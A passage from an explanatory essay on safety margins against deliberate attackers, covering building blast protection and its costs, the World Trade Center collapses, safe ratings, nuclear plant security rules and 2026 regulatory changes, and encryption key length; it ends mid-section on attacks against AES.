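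The first result is less certain because another change happened at about the same time. The United States and Cuba signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, weeks after American airports began screening all passengers, and many hijackers of the period had wanted to go to Cuba. The agreement may explain part of the fall in hijackings, but it does not obviously explain the rise in other kinds of hostage-taking, which is the evidence for displacement.

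Protection can also be useful even when it displaces attacks. Enders and Sandler counted attacks, and attacks differ greatly in how many people they kill. Suppose that fortifying an embassy prevents one bombing that would have killed 50 people but leads to five assassinations. The number of attacks rises by four, but 45 fewer people die. As in Bier and Gutfraind's examples, the benefit depends on how much less valuable the next-best target is.

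According to Building Design+Construction, the government moved the Murrah Building agencies that officials considered to be at special risk to other locations, and the new Oklahoma City building has no day-care centre. This lowers the risk to the remaining tenants, but whether it lowers the total risk depends on how well the other locations are protected.

Standards based on past attacks will also become outdated if better-protected government buildings lead attackers to choose other targets. The Pentagon exempts housing with 12 units or fewer per building, partly because terrorists have rarely attacked low-density housing. KGOU reported in 2015 that commercial buildings do not have to meet the federal standards because people do not see them as much of a target. Both judgements may be right, but attackers chose their past targets when government buildings were easier to attack.

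### Whether hardening is worth the cost

Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and a civil engineer, argue that counterterrorism, like other public spending on safety, should be judged by whether the lives it saves justify its cost. They consider it immoral as well as wasteful to spend public money on safety without asking this. They compare counterterrorism with the Los Angeles police, whose budget was $1.2 billion a year. If a life is worth $7 million, the police have to save about 170 lives a year to justify that budget. This is plausible, since the city has about 300 murders and a similar number of road deaths each year even with the police at work. Mueller and Stewart doubt that counterterrorism offers as many side benefits as ordinary policing.

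We can apply the same method to a building like the one in Oklahoma City. Suppose blast protection adds 5%, or about $1.7 million, to a construction cost of $34.3 million and would save 100 lives in an attack. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $700 million, so the protection pays for itself if the chance of such an attack during the building's life is at least 1 in 400. If the bomber would instead kill 60 people elsewhere, the protection saves a net 40 lives, and the chance has to be at least 1 in 160.

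If there were 1,000 similar buildings and one such attack every 50 years, an average building would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked over a 50-year life, too low to justify the expense. Without displacement, the protection would be worth buying only if it added no more than about 2% to the cost. But attackers do not choose buildings at random, so the chance for a well-known building with controversial tenants could be several times the average, which might justify the 5%. The Interagency Security Committee tries to identify such buildings by scoring symbolism and threat, though nobody can check the scores against a long record of attacks.

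One reply to Mueller and Stewart is that deaths are only part of the harm. The Interagency Security Committee worries that a successful attack on a prominent building could damage confidence in the government. The Pentagon counts "intangible costs" too, but simply assumes in its standard that these and the physical losses together exceed the cost of protection. If the intangible harm were as large as the value of the lives lost, the protection would be justified at half the chance of attack. Hardening every building would be justified only if the intangible harm were much larger.

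Attacks on government buildings may be rare because the buildings are protected, in which case their rarity does not show that the protection is unnecessary. This is difficult to test, because attackers who give up seldom leave a record. But large vehicle bombs have also been rare at American commercial buildings, most of which have no such protection. If protection were the main reason government buildings are seldom attacked, we would expect more attacks on the unprotected commercial ones. Good police work and a shortage of capable attackers probably explain more of the rarity.

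The case for protection is strongest in new buildings because, as the Pentagon notes, it costs least there. The Pentagon requires an entire existing building to meet its standards only in certain cases, for example when a renovation costs more than half as much as replacing the building, or when a warehouse becomes offices. Replacement windows and doors must always comply. The civilian rules let tenants refuse a measure that would bring little benefit for its cost, for example in a building whose lease is about to end.

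## The World Trade Center, 1993 and 2001: large reserves and an event outside the design basis

Terrorists attacked the twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 and 2001. In 1993 a bomb in the basement failed to bring down the tower above it. In 2001 an airliner hit each tower. Both survived the impact but later collapsed, one after 102 minutes and the other after 56. The frames had large reserves of strength, provided mainly to resist wind. The reserve against fire depended on a sprayed coating, and the aircraft knocked much of it off.

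### The basement bomb and the frame above it

On 26 February 1993, terrorists exploded a van bomb in the car park under the complex, killing six people and wrecking several basement levels. Leslie Robertson, who led the structural design, wrote that the towers withstood the attack "with little effort".

Each tower was about 63 metres square and 110 storeys high. NIST's *Final Report on the Collapse of the World Trade Center Towers* (2005), from the official investigation, describes four main parts of the structure. Each face had 59 steel columns, about a metre apart, and deep steel plates joined them at every floor. The outer wall therefore worked as a stiff tube, which resisted the wind and carried about half the weight. Another 47 columns, in a core around the lifts and stairs, carried the rest. Steel trusses spanned up to 18 metres between the core and the outer wall and supported thin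 concrete floors. At the top, braces called the hat truss tied the core to the outer wall.

The columns were heaviest at the bottom, where they carried every storey above. The bomb destroyed basement floors that braced these columns, but a thick column loses little strength when it loses a brace, as the Oklahoma City case showed. This is probably why the tower stood. The bomb did more harm to the safety systems. It cut the fire alarm's link to its control centre, and people took about four hours to leave. The Port Authority, the public agency that owned the towers, then installed a new alarm system, battery lighting and glowing strips in the stairs, and began holding fire drills twice a year.

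Robertson's team put wind gauges on three high points in lower Manhattan, compared the readings with a wind-tunnel model, and tested how much sway people would tolerate. The team designed the towers for wind loads well above those in the city's building code. As a result, the outer columns carried only about 20% of their capacity on a calm day, a factor of safety of about 5.

The designers knew much less about fire. In 1969 the Port Authority told a contractor to spray half an inch (13 mm) of insulation on the floor trusses, and NIST found no test or calculation to support that thickness. After the collapse, NIST tested four replicas of the floor in a furnace. Their fire ratings ranged from 45 minutes to two hours, and all four carried the full design load for about two hours without collapsing. A fire in 1975 had burned about a quarter of one floor and slightly bent four trusses. So the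 floors had a useful reserve against ordinary fires, as long as the coating stayed on.

### The aircraft the designers had in mind

A bomber had hit the Empire State Building in fog in 1945, and the designers of the new towers considered what a larger aircraft might do. There are conflicting accounts of what they studied. NIST found a three-page Port Authority document, formatted like talking points, about a Boeing 707 hitting a tower at 600 miles per hour (970 km/h). According to the document, the damage would be local and people outside the immediate area would be safe. NIST could not find the analysis behind it.

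Robertson remembered a milder case, a slow 707 lost in fog and looking for somewhere to land. His firm's account, LERA's *World Trade Center*, also describes an accidental impact. Shortly after the attacks, another engineer recalled Robertson saying that he had designed the building for a 707 "to smash into it", but without giving a speed (Steins 2001, *WTC Designed To Survive A Plane Crash*).

The difference in speed matters because, if "slow" means 200 miles per hour, the same aircraft at 600 has nine times the kinetic energy. The aircraft in 2001 flew at about 443 and 542 miles per hour, within the range in the Port Authority's document and far outside Robertson's. That the towers survived the impacts does not settle which account is right, since a frame designed for hurricanes might have survived without any aircraft study.

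The two accounts also differ on fuel. The Port Authority promised that people away from the impact would be safe, which implies someone thought the fire would be manageable. But NIST found no evidence that anyone had estimated the size of a fire from thousands of gallons of jet fuel, and Robertson wrote that his team prepared no designs for one. The difference between a 707 and the Boeing 767s that hit the towers was minor by comparison. The 707's maximum take-off weight was only 15% lower and its fuel capacity only 4% lower, according to *Why Did the World Trade Center Collapse?* (Bažant and Zhou, 2001).

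"We didn't have suicidal terrorists in mind," Robertson told the New York Academy of Sciences. A pilot lost in fog tries to slow down and avoid buildings, and will probably have burned most of the fuel by the time of landing. The hijackers were aiming at the towers, flying fast, and early in transcontinental flights.

### Surviving the impact

NIST reconstructed the damage from photographs, recovered steel and computer simulations. Its counts of severed core columns are ranges because nobody could see inside.

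| | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Time of impact | 8:46 | 9:03 |
| Speed (km/h) | 713 | 872 |
| Floors hit | 93 to 99 | 77 to 85 |
| Outer columns severed, of 236 | 35 | 33 |
| Core columns severed, of 47 | 3 to 6 | 5 to 10 |
| Core columns stripped of insulation on at least one floor | 43 | 39 |
| Floor area with stripped trusses (square metres) | 5,600 | 7,400 |
| Minutes until collapse | 102 | 56 |

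The aircraft cut a hole more than half the width of the north tower's face. Unlike the Murrah Building, the tower could carry the load around the hole, through its closely spaced columns and the plates between them. The hat truss also shifted load between the walls and the core. If the surviving outer columns had shared the weight equally, their average load would have risen from 20% of capacity to about 23.5%. The columns beside the hole took much more than that, but they had enough spare capacity to carry it.

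The sideways push was small for such a heavy building. Bažant and Zhou estimated it from momentum. An aircraft of 179 tonnes flying at 550 km/h, hitting a tower that responds like a mass of 141,000 tonnes, sets it moving at only 0.19 metres per second. With a natural period of about 14 seconds, the tower would swing about

0.19 × 14 / 2π ≈ 0.4 metres

which is well within what the designers allowed for wind. NIST found that the top of the south tower, which took the faster impact, swung nearly 0.7 metres. That was more than a third of the sway expected in a hurricane. The tower then swung at almost the same rate as an undamaged one, so the frame as a whole had lost little of its stiffness.

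### Fire on bare steel

The jet fuel started fires on several floors at once but burned away within minutes. Office furniture and paper kept the fires going. These combustibles burned out in about 20 minutes in any one place, so the fires moved across the floors. Gas temperatures near the flames reached about 1,000 °C. Steel loses about 20% of its yield strength at 300 °C, and above 500 °C it weakens severely and deforms slowly under a steady load. In NIST's simulations, steel that kept its insulation rarely passed 400 °C in the north tower or 500 °C in the south, but bare trusses heated much faster.

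In the north tower, the fires moved from the north side, where the aircraft had entered, towards the south. The core columns weakened and shortened, and the hat truss transferred about a fifth of the core's load to the outer walls. On the south side, the long floors between the 95th and 99th storeys sagged. Most of their connections held, so the floors pulled the south wall inwards. A photograph taken at 10:23 shows the wall bowed in by up to 1.4 metres. The bowed columns then buckled and passed their load to their neighbours, which also buckled. The top of the building tilted south and fell.

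In the south tower, the aircraft hit to one side and severed core columns at the south-east corner. The core leaned toward that corner, and the load on the east wall rose by about 24%. The fires stayed on the east side, where debris had stripped the most insulation. The east wall was visibly bowing within 18 minutes of the impact, and its collapse caused the top of the tower to fall to the east and south. The south tower came down in little more than half the time the north tower took, although Bažant and Zhou gave an off-centre impact as an example of a less severe attack.

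The outer columns failed while carrying only about a quarter of the load they could have borne when cold and straight. They had started at about 20% of capacity, and NIST calculates that the weight shifted from the core increased their load by only 20% to 25% on average. But a column that has bowed by a distance e under a load P must also resist a bending moment of P × e, which increases the bow. The heat had weakened the steel too, so the factor of safety of about 4, calculated for cold, straight columns, no longer applied.

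The strong connections that had helped the towers survive the impact also let the sagging floors pull on the walls.

### Two loads that arrived together

NIST concluded that the impact and the fires would probably not have brought down either tower if most of the insulation had stayed in place, and that a similar fire without the aircraft would probably not have brought one down either. The towers had enough reserve to survive the impact or a fire alone, but the aircraft caused both within a second, much as one bomb had broken neighbouring columns together in Oklahoma City. The impact also cut the water supply to the sprinklers and broke windows, which let in air for the fires.

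NIST found that the thickness of the insulation did not play a governing role, because debris removed thick and thin coatings alike. The Port Authority had upgraded the fire floors of the north tower before the attack, and the coating on the trusses there averaged 64 mm, compared with about 19 mm on floors with the original coating. How well the coating stuck mattered more. NIST measured that it stuck to steel with primer paint, as in the towers, only a third to a half as strongly as to unpainted steel. The estimates of lost insulation count only areas that debris hit directly, so vibration may have shaken off more.

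The towers had a weakness similar to that of the door in the earlier example, which could resist a ram but not a cutting torch. Their large reserve of strength against sideways loads did not protect trusses without fireproofing from the heat, though it did delay the collapse.

### Whether there was enough time

About 17,400 people were in the towers when the first aircraft hit. About 87% escaped, including 99% of those below the impact floors. In the 16 minutes between the two strikes, about 3,000 people in the south tower got below the floors that the second aircraft would hit. The attack killed 2,749 people in New York, including 421 emergency responders.

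The stairs had the same weakness as the fire protection. A spare stairway adds little protection if one event can destroy it together with the others. Each tower had three stairways, where the city's older code would have required six. In the north tower they were close together at the impact floors, and the aircraft destroyed all three, trapping 1,355 people. In the south tower they were farther apart, and one remained passable. Eighteen people escaped by it from the impact floors or above, where 619 others died.

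The time margin for evacuation was also smaller than the survival rate suggests, because the towers were only a third to a half full. NIST estimated that if each tower had held 20,000 people, evacuation would have taken just over three hours and about 14,000 people might have died. Dividing the time available by the time needed gives a factor of safety of about 0.6 for a full north tower and 0.3 for a full south tower.

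### Why the falling top did not stop

NIST followed the sequence in detail only until each tower began to fall. Bažant and Zhou, who submitted the first version of their paper two days after the attacks, analysed the collapse that followed. They assumed that most of the columns on one storey had failed and asked whether the structure below could stop the part above.

They first treated the lower structure as a spring of stiffness C. If a mass m falls a height h onto it, the largest force, as a multiple of the weight mg, is

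1 + √(1 + 2Ch/mg)

With h = 0, this gives 2, the doubling that Hayes and colleagues used for the sudden loss of a support in the Murrah Building. With a one-storey fall of 3.7 metres, a mass of 58,000 tonnes and a stiffness of 71 billion newtons per metre, it gives about 31, which is more than any ordinary factor of safety covers.

Steel columns would bend permanently long before the force reached 31 times the weight, so the better test is whether bending could absorb the energy of the fall. After falling through two storeys, the top of the north tower would have released about

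58,000,000 × 9.8 × 7.4 ≈ 4.2 billion joules

The columns could absorb at most about 0.5 billion joules by folding up completely. The exact figures give a ratio of 8.4. The true ratio was probably higher, because Bažant and Zhou assumed that the steel never fractured and that every column shared the impact equally. They estimated the sizes of the columns and accepted that their figures could be wrong by a factor of 2, which would still leave the ratio well above 1. They also assumed steel temperatures above 800 °C. NIST found no evidence of such temperatures in the recovered steel, but the energy calculation does not depend on how hot the columns were, because it starts after they have failed.

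The same paper explains why the top of the south tower did not topple like a tree. To pivot about its base, the top would have needed a horizontal force of up to three-eighths of its weight, about 320 million newtons. The paper estimates that a single column could resist about 0.24 million newtons, so even all 236 outer columns together would have supplied less than a fifth of the force.

### Challenges to the explanation

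Schneider (2017), in *Energy Estimates of Progressive Floor Collapses and the World Trade Center Catastrophe*, objects that Bažant and Zhou tested only whether the fall would stop at the first opportunity. Lower floors might still stop it under a less demanding condition. The correction is fair, but on Bažant and Zhou's figures, each further storey releases at least 2.1 billion joules and absorbs at most 0.5 billion. The columns would have to absorb about four times as much before the fall began to slow.

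Korol and colleagues (2016) argue that the structure had enough resistance to prevent a total collapse, whatever started the local failure. In *Professor Bažant's Incorrect Concept of the Destruction of the WTC Twin Towers*, a campaigning paper, the engineers Angle and Szamboti (2024) contend that mathematical errors invalidate both Bažant's theory and the NIST report. To make this case, critics have to show that the structure could absorb several times more energy than Bažant and Zhou allowed when they assumed the steel could bend without limit. The columns were thicker lower down, which helps the critics' case, but the falling mass also grew with every storey.

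Critics often point out that Bažant and Zhou wrongly described the collapse as almost free fall, lasting about nine seconds. In *What Did and Did Not Cause Collapse of World Trade Center*, Bažant and other colleagues later calculated a longer fall, which fitted the seismic record much better.

NIST found no evidence for the claim, made by some critics, that explosives brought the towers down. It said that videos from several angles show each collapse starting at the floors with impact damage and fire and then moving downwards. It attributed the jets of smoke from lower windows to air that the falling mass pushed out like a piston.

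A stronger objection is that NIST fitted its simulations to the events they were supposed to explain. It simulated less and more severe damage, dropped the milder versions when they did not match observations, and adjusted the pull of the floors on the walls. NIST answered that it kept every adjustment within physically realistic limits. Even so, some results were only roughly right. The simulated north tower became unstable at 100 minutes, close to the actual 102, but the simulated south tower did so at 43 minutes instead of 56. The recovered steel could not resolve the objection, because none of it came from places where the model predicted the highest temperatures. The best independent evidence is photographs of the walls bowing inwards, which is hard to explain without sagging floors.

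### What entered the building codes

NIST made 30 recommendations, and American code writers adopted many of the practical ones. The 2009 International Building Code, the model for most state codes, addresses several of the shared weaknesses that the aircraft exposed. It requires an extra stairway in most buildings over 420 feet (128 metres), unless they have lifts designed for evacuation. Above that height, sprayed insulation must stick nearly seven times as strongly as the basic requirement, walls around stairs must resist impact, and at least two pipes must supply the sprinklers in each zone. Tall buildings also need glowing markings on escape routes.

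The code writers did less about the structure itself. NIST wanted designers to aim for buildings in which an uncontrolled fire burns out without causing a collapse. The code still relies mainly on hourly ratings from furnace tests of separate parts, which do not show how a whole frame behaves when hot floors pull on its walls. The 2009 code added rules for tying together the frames of certain important tall buildings to guard against progressive collapse, but no general requirement to check what happens when a column is lost. It does not require any building to withstand an airliner's impact, and NIST had not asked for that.

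### Should ordinary buildings withstand airliners?

Robertson answered that engineers "should not and cannot" design buildings for such impacts, and that the effort should go into keeping aircraft away. In *Twin Towers engineer blamed himself after 9/11*, an interview he gave at 90, he said that buildings should be "built for people, not for attacks". He was less certain about his own towers, writing that he could no doubt have made them more robust, and that only careful thought can distinguish a useful increase in strength from needless caution.

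Bažant and Zhou also considered full protection nearly impossible. A hardened round tube with tiny windows might deflect much of the debris and fuel, but they doubted anyone would want to work in it. They still recommended research into delaying collapse, better-protected stairs, and designs that could survive a lesser attack. They also proposed, as a general rule, that if a building loses a specified minority of the columns on one floor, the mass that falls should be too small to overload the structure below.

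NIST likewise accepted that buildings for general use are not designed for attacks this severe, but it wanted owners and officials to set higher requirements for tall buildings at special risk because of their fame or function. Nuclear reactors, where a breach could harm people far away, have separate rules on aircraft impact.

Designing every office tower to withstand an airliner impact is hard to justify, since few will ever be attacked and a larger or faster aircraft could exceed whatever limit the designers chose. Insulation that stays on and stairways that are far apart are much easier to justify, because they cost little by comparison, also help in ordinary fires and explosions, and can give people more time to leave even if the building eventually falls.

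## Safes and nuclear plants: margins measured in minutes until help arrives

People buy safes because they expect an attacker, and American nuclear plants have had to plan for armed attackers since the late 1970s. In both cases the margin is mostly one of time, because the defenders have to arrive in fewer minutes than the attacker needs.

### What a safe's rating promises

The American standard for such safes is *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), or UL 687, from UL, a testing organization formerly called Underwriters Laboratories. UL's testers attack a sample safe with a stated set of tools and time how long it holds out. Each class is named for the kinds of tool and the number of minutes. TL-15 means 15 minutes against tools, TL-30 means 30, and TRTL-30 means 30 minutes against torches as well as tools. The most demanding class, TXTL-60X6, means 60 minutes against tools, torches and explosives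 on all six sides.

The minutes are net working time, so the clock stops when the testers rest or change tools. The dealer Safe & Vault Store notes that net working time is typically only a fraction of the time a professional would need for a real break-in. For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches (39 square centimetres) through the door or front face. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes the TL-15 class as offering only "a limited degree of protection".

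UL measures the strength of a safe by having people try to get in, so the measurement includes a search for weak points, unlike a machine load test on a beam. The result covers only the attacks that the testers were allowed to make. A TL rating does not cover attacks with a torch, and for the basic TL classes the testers attack only the door and front face.

The rating is the safe's resistance, and the load is the time available to the burglar. If an alarm sounds at the first blow and the police arrive in 10 minutes, a TL-30 safe has a factor of safety of at least 3. If the same safe is in a shop with no alarm that is closed for 36 hours, the factor is 30 minutes divided by 2,160, or about 0.014. A safe with ten times the rating would still fall short by a factor of seven. Without detection and response, a stronger safe only delays the burglar. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can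 also work undisturbed, so encryption needs a margin that doesn't depend on a response.

### Delay counts only after detection

Security engineers follow the rule that, once the defenders detect an attacker, the delay remaining on the attacker's route must exceed the guards' response time. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, therefore measures delay from the first point of detection.

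The military's criteria for electronic security systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), include an example in which an intruder needs 8 minutes 39 seconds to cross a site and do the damage. The table below uses the midpoint of each range in that example and an assumed guard response time of five minutes.

| Step | Time taken | Delay left if the first alarm comes at the end of this step | Delay left ÷ response time |
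|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 9 s | 8 min 30 s | 1.7 |
| Cross open ground | 60 s | 7 min 30 s | 1.5 |
| Break through the outer door | 90 s | 6 min | 1.2 |
| Break through the hardened inner door | 3 min | 3 min | 0.6 |
| Do the damage | 3 min | None | 0 |

The guards arrive in time if the first alarm comes from the fence or the outer door, but too late if it comes from the inner door. Replacing the outer door with one that takes three minutes to break gives them another 90 seconds if the fence sensor works, but no extra time if the first alarm comes when that door opens.

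Delays and response times vary, so the reliability index applies here too. Suppose the delay after a fence alarm averages 510 seconds and the guards take an average of 300 seconds to respond, each with a standard deviation of 60. The mean surplus is 210 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 85, which gives an index of 2.5. The guards will then be late about once in 150 attacks. If the fence sensor also misses one intruder in ten, and no later alarm comes in time, the guards fail about 11% of the time. Nearly all these failures come from missed detections, so a better sensor would help much more than a thicker door. An attacker who knows where the sensor is weak will get past it more often than one time in ten.

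Attackers can also choose their route, so a door that takes ten minutes to break adds little protection if the wall beside it takes two. *M5-C* (2025), a training course from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), therefore lists "balanced delay" among its principles, along with placing the delay after detection.

### The attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat

Guards who arrive in time must also be able to stop the attackers, which depends on how many attackers there are and what they carry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, therefore specifies a design-basis threat, the attacker that every plant must be able to defend itself against with guards the owner employs or hires.

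The public version, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment matters and may have help from an insider. They can come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. Plants must also prepare for cyber attacks and for vehicle bombs on land or water, which may accompany an assault. NRC gives the number of attackers and the bomb size only in restricted documents, as the Pentagon did with its explosive weights.

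*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how NRC chose the details. NRC's threat analysts read intelligence reports and consider, for each weapon or tactic, who has used it, where, how often and against what kind of target. They first added a vehicle bomb to the threat after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. After the attacks of September 2001 they recommended more attackers, a larger bomb and a longer list of weapons, and the commission issued a revised threat in April 2003.

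The analysts had little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so they had to extrapolate from other attacks. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because they thought a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it could strike.

Even the thorough investigation of the 2001 hijackings did not settle how many attackers a nuclear plant should prepare for. Nineteen men carried out the hijackings, and several people who commented on NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that made the new threat permanent, wanted plants to prepare for about as many. NRC replied that the government's official terrorism report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The largest team had five men, so counting the hijackings as one attack instead of four nearly quadruples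 the number of attackers to plan for, and a longer record of attacks would still leave planners to choose how to count them.

### What a private guard force can be expected to face

The design-basis threat is the set of attack features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend", not the worst attack that NRC considers possible. The state is responsible for anything beyond it. An older rule, from 1967, divides responsibility similarly by excusing plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The Congressional Research Service (2008) traces this rule to the fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. NRC did not use it to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda.

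There is a good case for such a limit. An owner who had to match any conceivable attacker could never finish preparing, and few people would want power companies to maintain private armies. But the limit means that the defenders' strength partly determines the load they must withstand, as with the 17 kPa standard for British panel blocks. The NRC relies on the state to catch large plots early.

GAO found the process "generally logical and well-defined" but criticized two parts of it. First, the threat analysts themselves collected the industry's comments on their draft, then dropped certain weapons that the industry had objected to as too expensive to defend against or typical of an enemy of the United States. The analysts also decided against a larger vehicle bomb after hearing comments. GAO thought this made it look as if NRC had based the threat on what the industry found feasible. Second,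 the commissioners removed two weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use, without explicit criteria for what was reasonable to expect of private guards.

NRC officials replied that the analysts had changed their recommendations because of further work on the intelligence and on what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. They opposed detailed criteria because these would reduce the commissioners' discretion. NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations, but it later moved the handling of industry comments away from the threat analysts, as GAO recorded in its follow-up.

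GAO did not show that the industry's objections caused the changes. But outsiders cannot check a secret threat against the evidence, so they have to judge it by the process that produced it. The industry also had a strong financial reason to object. It estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks using simulated weapons. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors studied the plant's defences and ran attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock attacking force tried to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment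 whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. A second shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at power plants and fuel facilities. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. In the marginal exercise, the attackers reached only part of a target set. Two failures in 33 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 20%. This rate is not comparable with the targets in structural codes, because those targets account for the low probability of an extreme load, whereas the exercises start with an attack already under way.

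The results have improved greatly since the 1990s. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC's security rules.

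Plants know that an exercise is coming, whereas a real attack would come without warning. At one exercise, GAO saw a lapse in secrecy that may have revealed the planned scenario to the guards. The mock attackers are also limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design-basis threat, so defeating them shows little about how a plant would do against a stronger force. By 2006 NRC had approved harder exercises for plants that volunteered after clearly winning their first two. Such exercises could show whether protection declines gradually beyond the design-basis threat or fails suddenly at a "cliff edge" like the one Arup found with key elements.

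### Who enforces the limits

A margin measured in minutes protects a safe or a plant only if someone limits the attacker's tools, numbers or time. An alarm and the police limit a burglar's time, but nobody limits burglars to the tools on UL's list. At a nuclear plant, the guards limit the attackers' time. Police and intelligence agencies have to limit the attackers' numbers and weapons, and the mock attacks do not directly test how well those agencies do this.

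The design-basis threat does not include an attack from the air, and preventing one is left entirely to security outside the plant. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned NRC to require steel shields around reactors that could withstand a jumbo jet. When NRC proposed the new design-basis threat in 2005, it held that stronger airport and airline security would protect plants best. It did require plants to have readily available measures to limit the consequences of an impact.

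In 2009 the NRC went further for new reactors. Its aircraft-impact rule, 10 CFR 50.150, required applicants to assess what a large commercial aircraft would do to their design. They also had to include features that would, with less reliance on operator action, keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and keep the spent fuel cooled or its pool intact. The NRC treated the impact as an event beyond the design basis, so applicants could use realistic calculations instead of the usual conservative ones. The rule does not depend on keeping hijackers out of cockpits, but it came too late to affect the design of reactors already running.

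### The changes of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. In April 2026 the commission decided to stop staging mock attacks when the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Until then, plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios. Afterward, NRC will observe one exercise run by each plant.

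In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed keeping the design-basis threat but dropping the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Plants could rely partly on the police, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order.

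Another part of the proposal would exempt a plant from most physical security requirements if the design-basis attackers could not cause a radiation release above set limits, even with no guards or operators to stop them. Such a plant would resemble a building that can lose any column without collapsing, and the guards' response time would matter much less.

NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC 2026). Lyman replied in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that police have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to defeat such attackers. He also objected that plants running their own exercises can bias them in the guards' favour. The industry had proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and the former Navy SEAL who led NRC's tests called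 it "rubber-stamping".

A fixed minimum of ten responders is a crude rule. By the timing rule, police who need 20 minutes can replace guards who need five, if the barriers hold the attackers for more than 20 minutes after the alarm and the police can then defeat them. A realistic exercise could show whether a particular plant meets both conditions. But the NRC is proposing to replace fixed requirements with proof of performance just as it prepares to let the plants run the most realistic test of performance themselves. Either change might be reasonable alone, but together they would put owners, who save money by employing fewer guards, in charge of testing whether the remaining guards are enough.

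## Encryption keys: a margin that grows faster than the attacker's budget

Once someone has copied an encrypted file, the owner can no longer guard that copy or strengthen its encryption, so the whole margin has to be in place when the file is encrypted. Even so, key length is the clearest example of a margin that works against a deliberate attacker.

An encryption key is a string of random bits, each 0 or 1. A cipher uses the key to scramble a message, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The simplest attack is exhaustive search, trying keys until one produces readable text. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds only one bit to what the user must store.

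### From 56 bits to 256

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American government cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 million billion keys. By the 1990s that was too few. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a search machine in under a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a DES key after 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second, according to EFF. At that rate a full search would have taken nine and a half days, but the key turned up about a quarter of the way through. Rambus reports that the machine had over 37,000 search units and that most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. The next year the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF's *Cracking DES*).

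A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a 56-bit key, which multiplies the search by 2⁷², or about 5,000 billion billion. A billion key-search machines at $250,000 each would cost about twice the world's yearly economic output and still need 120 billion years to try every key.

*Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) bases a more generous bound on the Bitcoin network, whose miners were then computing about 2⁷⁴ hashes (a basic cryptographic operation) every ten minutes. In the table, testing a key is assumed to take as long as computing a hash.

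| Key length | Full search by the 1998 machine | Full search by all Bitcoin miners, about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 9.5 days | 2 milliseconds |
| 80 bits | 435,000 years | 11 hours |
| 128 bits | 10²⁰ years | 340 billion years |
| 256 bits | 10⁵⁸ years | 10⁵⁰ years |

A 128-bit key would still last 340,000 years if the network became a million times faster. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, adding one bit to the key every two years cancels the gain. At that rate, the 72 extra bits that a 128-bit key has over a DES key offset 144 years of hardware improvement.

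A longer key adds little work for the defender. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore increases the user's work by about 40% and multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸. Distance from a bomb is a much weaker margin. By the cube-root law, offsetting 72 doublings of the charge would mean moving the bomb from 15 metres to 250,000 kilometres from a building, about two-thirds of the distance to the Moon.

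An attacker who can choose among targets has an advantage here too, but the defender can calculate exactly how large it is. Breaking any one of M n-bit keys takes only about 2ⁿ/M attempts. With a million keys, the attacker's work falls by a factor of a million, and adding 20 bits to each key restores the original margin. The defender doesn't have to allow for unknown weak keys, because random keys are all equally hard to guess, unlike passwords that people choose for themselves.

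### Extra rounds

Exhaustive search is the attacker's best option only if the cipher leaves no pattern to exploit. A single round of AES leaves obvious patterns, and each further round hides them better. Cryptographers therefore test the cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the number of rounds in the full cipher minus the largest number that any known attack can break.

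Aumasson's survey gives these attacks on AES with a 128-bit key:

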